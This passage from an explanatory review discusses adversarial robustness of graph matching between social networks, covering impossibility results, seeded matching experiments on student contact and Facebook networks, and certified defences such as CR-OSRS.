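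The analyst can't measure the damage from the networks alone, either. Agterberg and colleagues proved that no estimate based only on the structure can reliably show how many of the right people are near the top of the list, because the same structure can have different right answers. This supports both the lesson of the exchange between Cara and Eli and the claim that damage to matching is hard to detect. But the comparison with classification is slightly unfair, because a classifier learns from labelled examples and the nomination rules in these theorems don't. Agterberg and colleagues recommend more supervision, such as having a person check the top candidates, though this takes effort.

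The researchers' first experiment shows that a network can be hard to search even when nobody attacks it. It used records of who met whom among 156 high school students and a Facebook network of 134 students, 82 of whom appear in both. The program was given ten true pairs and had to find the others, and the results were averaged over 500 random choices of those ten. The program found fewer of the right people, at every length of candidate list, when the Facebook network included the 52 students with no counterpart than when it included only the 82 shared students.

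A cleaning step reduced the damage from contamination on real and synthetic data, but Agterberg and colleagues couldn't prove that it works, because the cleaning depends on the observed network. Its benefit also varied widely with the choice of known pairs, so the average benefit over many choices may be a poor guide to the benefit with the ten pairs a particular analyst has.

### Certificates for pairs of graphs

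Certificates for one graph rely on votes, either among a fixed set of classes, as in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020), or on a yes-or-no question, as in the community certificate of Jia and colleagues.

A vote on entire matchings fails quickly as the networks grow. Suppose each person gets the right partner in 99% of the copies, independently of the others. With ten people, the whole matching is right in 90% of the copies and wins the vote. With 1,000 people, it is right in about one copy in 23,000. Almost every copy produces a different matching, so no matching comes near a majority, even though each is about 99% correct.

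Noise is also more harmful with two graphs. If a program deletes 80% of a single graph's edges at random, a node classifier may still work on the remaining 20%. If it deletes 80% of the edges from each of two graphs independently, only 4% of their shared edges survive in both. An edge left in one graph then has at most a 20% chance of appearing in the other, so even two networks that were identical before the deletion no longer look much alike. Deleting the same edges from both graphs would avoid this, but that requires knowing the matching first.

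CR-OSRS, presented at KDD in 2024, addresses both problems for visual graph matching. It uses correlated noise that reflects the structure among the keypoints, instead of disturbing each one independently. To handle the huge number of possible matchings, it groups together those similar to a central matching. It then takes a vote on whether the output falls inside this group, a yes-or-no question like the one Jia and colleagues used.

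Using a group of similar matchings makes a certificate possible, but gives a less specific answer than a single matching. A wider group wins the vote more easily but gives the user less information about any particular pair. The noise is also continuous, so it suits positions and colours in an image but doesn't directly cover an attacker who adds or deletes friendships.

Someone who needs to certify only individual pairs has a simpler option. For each person, the program counts how often each possible partner wins and certifies a partner only if the lower limit on its share stays above one half after the worst permitted attack. Two people can't be certified with the same partner, because if both had that partner in more than half of the copies, they would both have it in at least one copy, which a one-to-one matching rules out. The standard two-way vote applies to each certified pair. It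 is unclear whether enough pairs would pass in practice, because the noise still damages the similarity between the graphs.

### Gaps that theory hasn't shown to be hard

The proofs establish limits for matchers that use structure alone. Most of the matchers in the attack experiments also trained on anchors, which made up between 10% and 90% of the known pairs, and some used features as well. Anchors for Cara's friends don't prevent the exchange with Eli, but a matching profile picture might. Ameen and Hajek leave matching with known pairs to future work, so their impossibility theorem doesn't show how well an operator with both anchors and profiles could do.

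Theory and experiments also limit the attacker in different ways. In the theory, the attacker can rewire every edge of a corrupted node. If 10% of the nodes are corrupted at random, about 19% of all edges have at least one corrupted end, and the attacker can add any number of new edges. The experiments usually allow changes to 5% of the edges, spread over any nodes. This attacker can't carry out most of the exchanges in the proofs, but can make small changes around many more nodes. A theorem for a budget of edges would show whether GMA's results are close to the worst case, and the existing proofs give no reason to think such a theorem is impossible.
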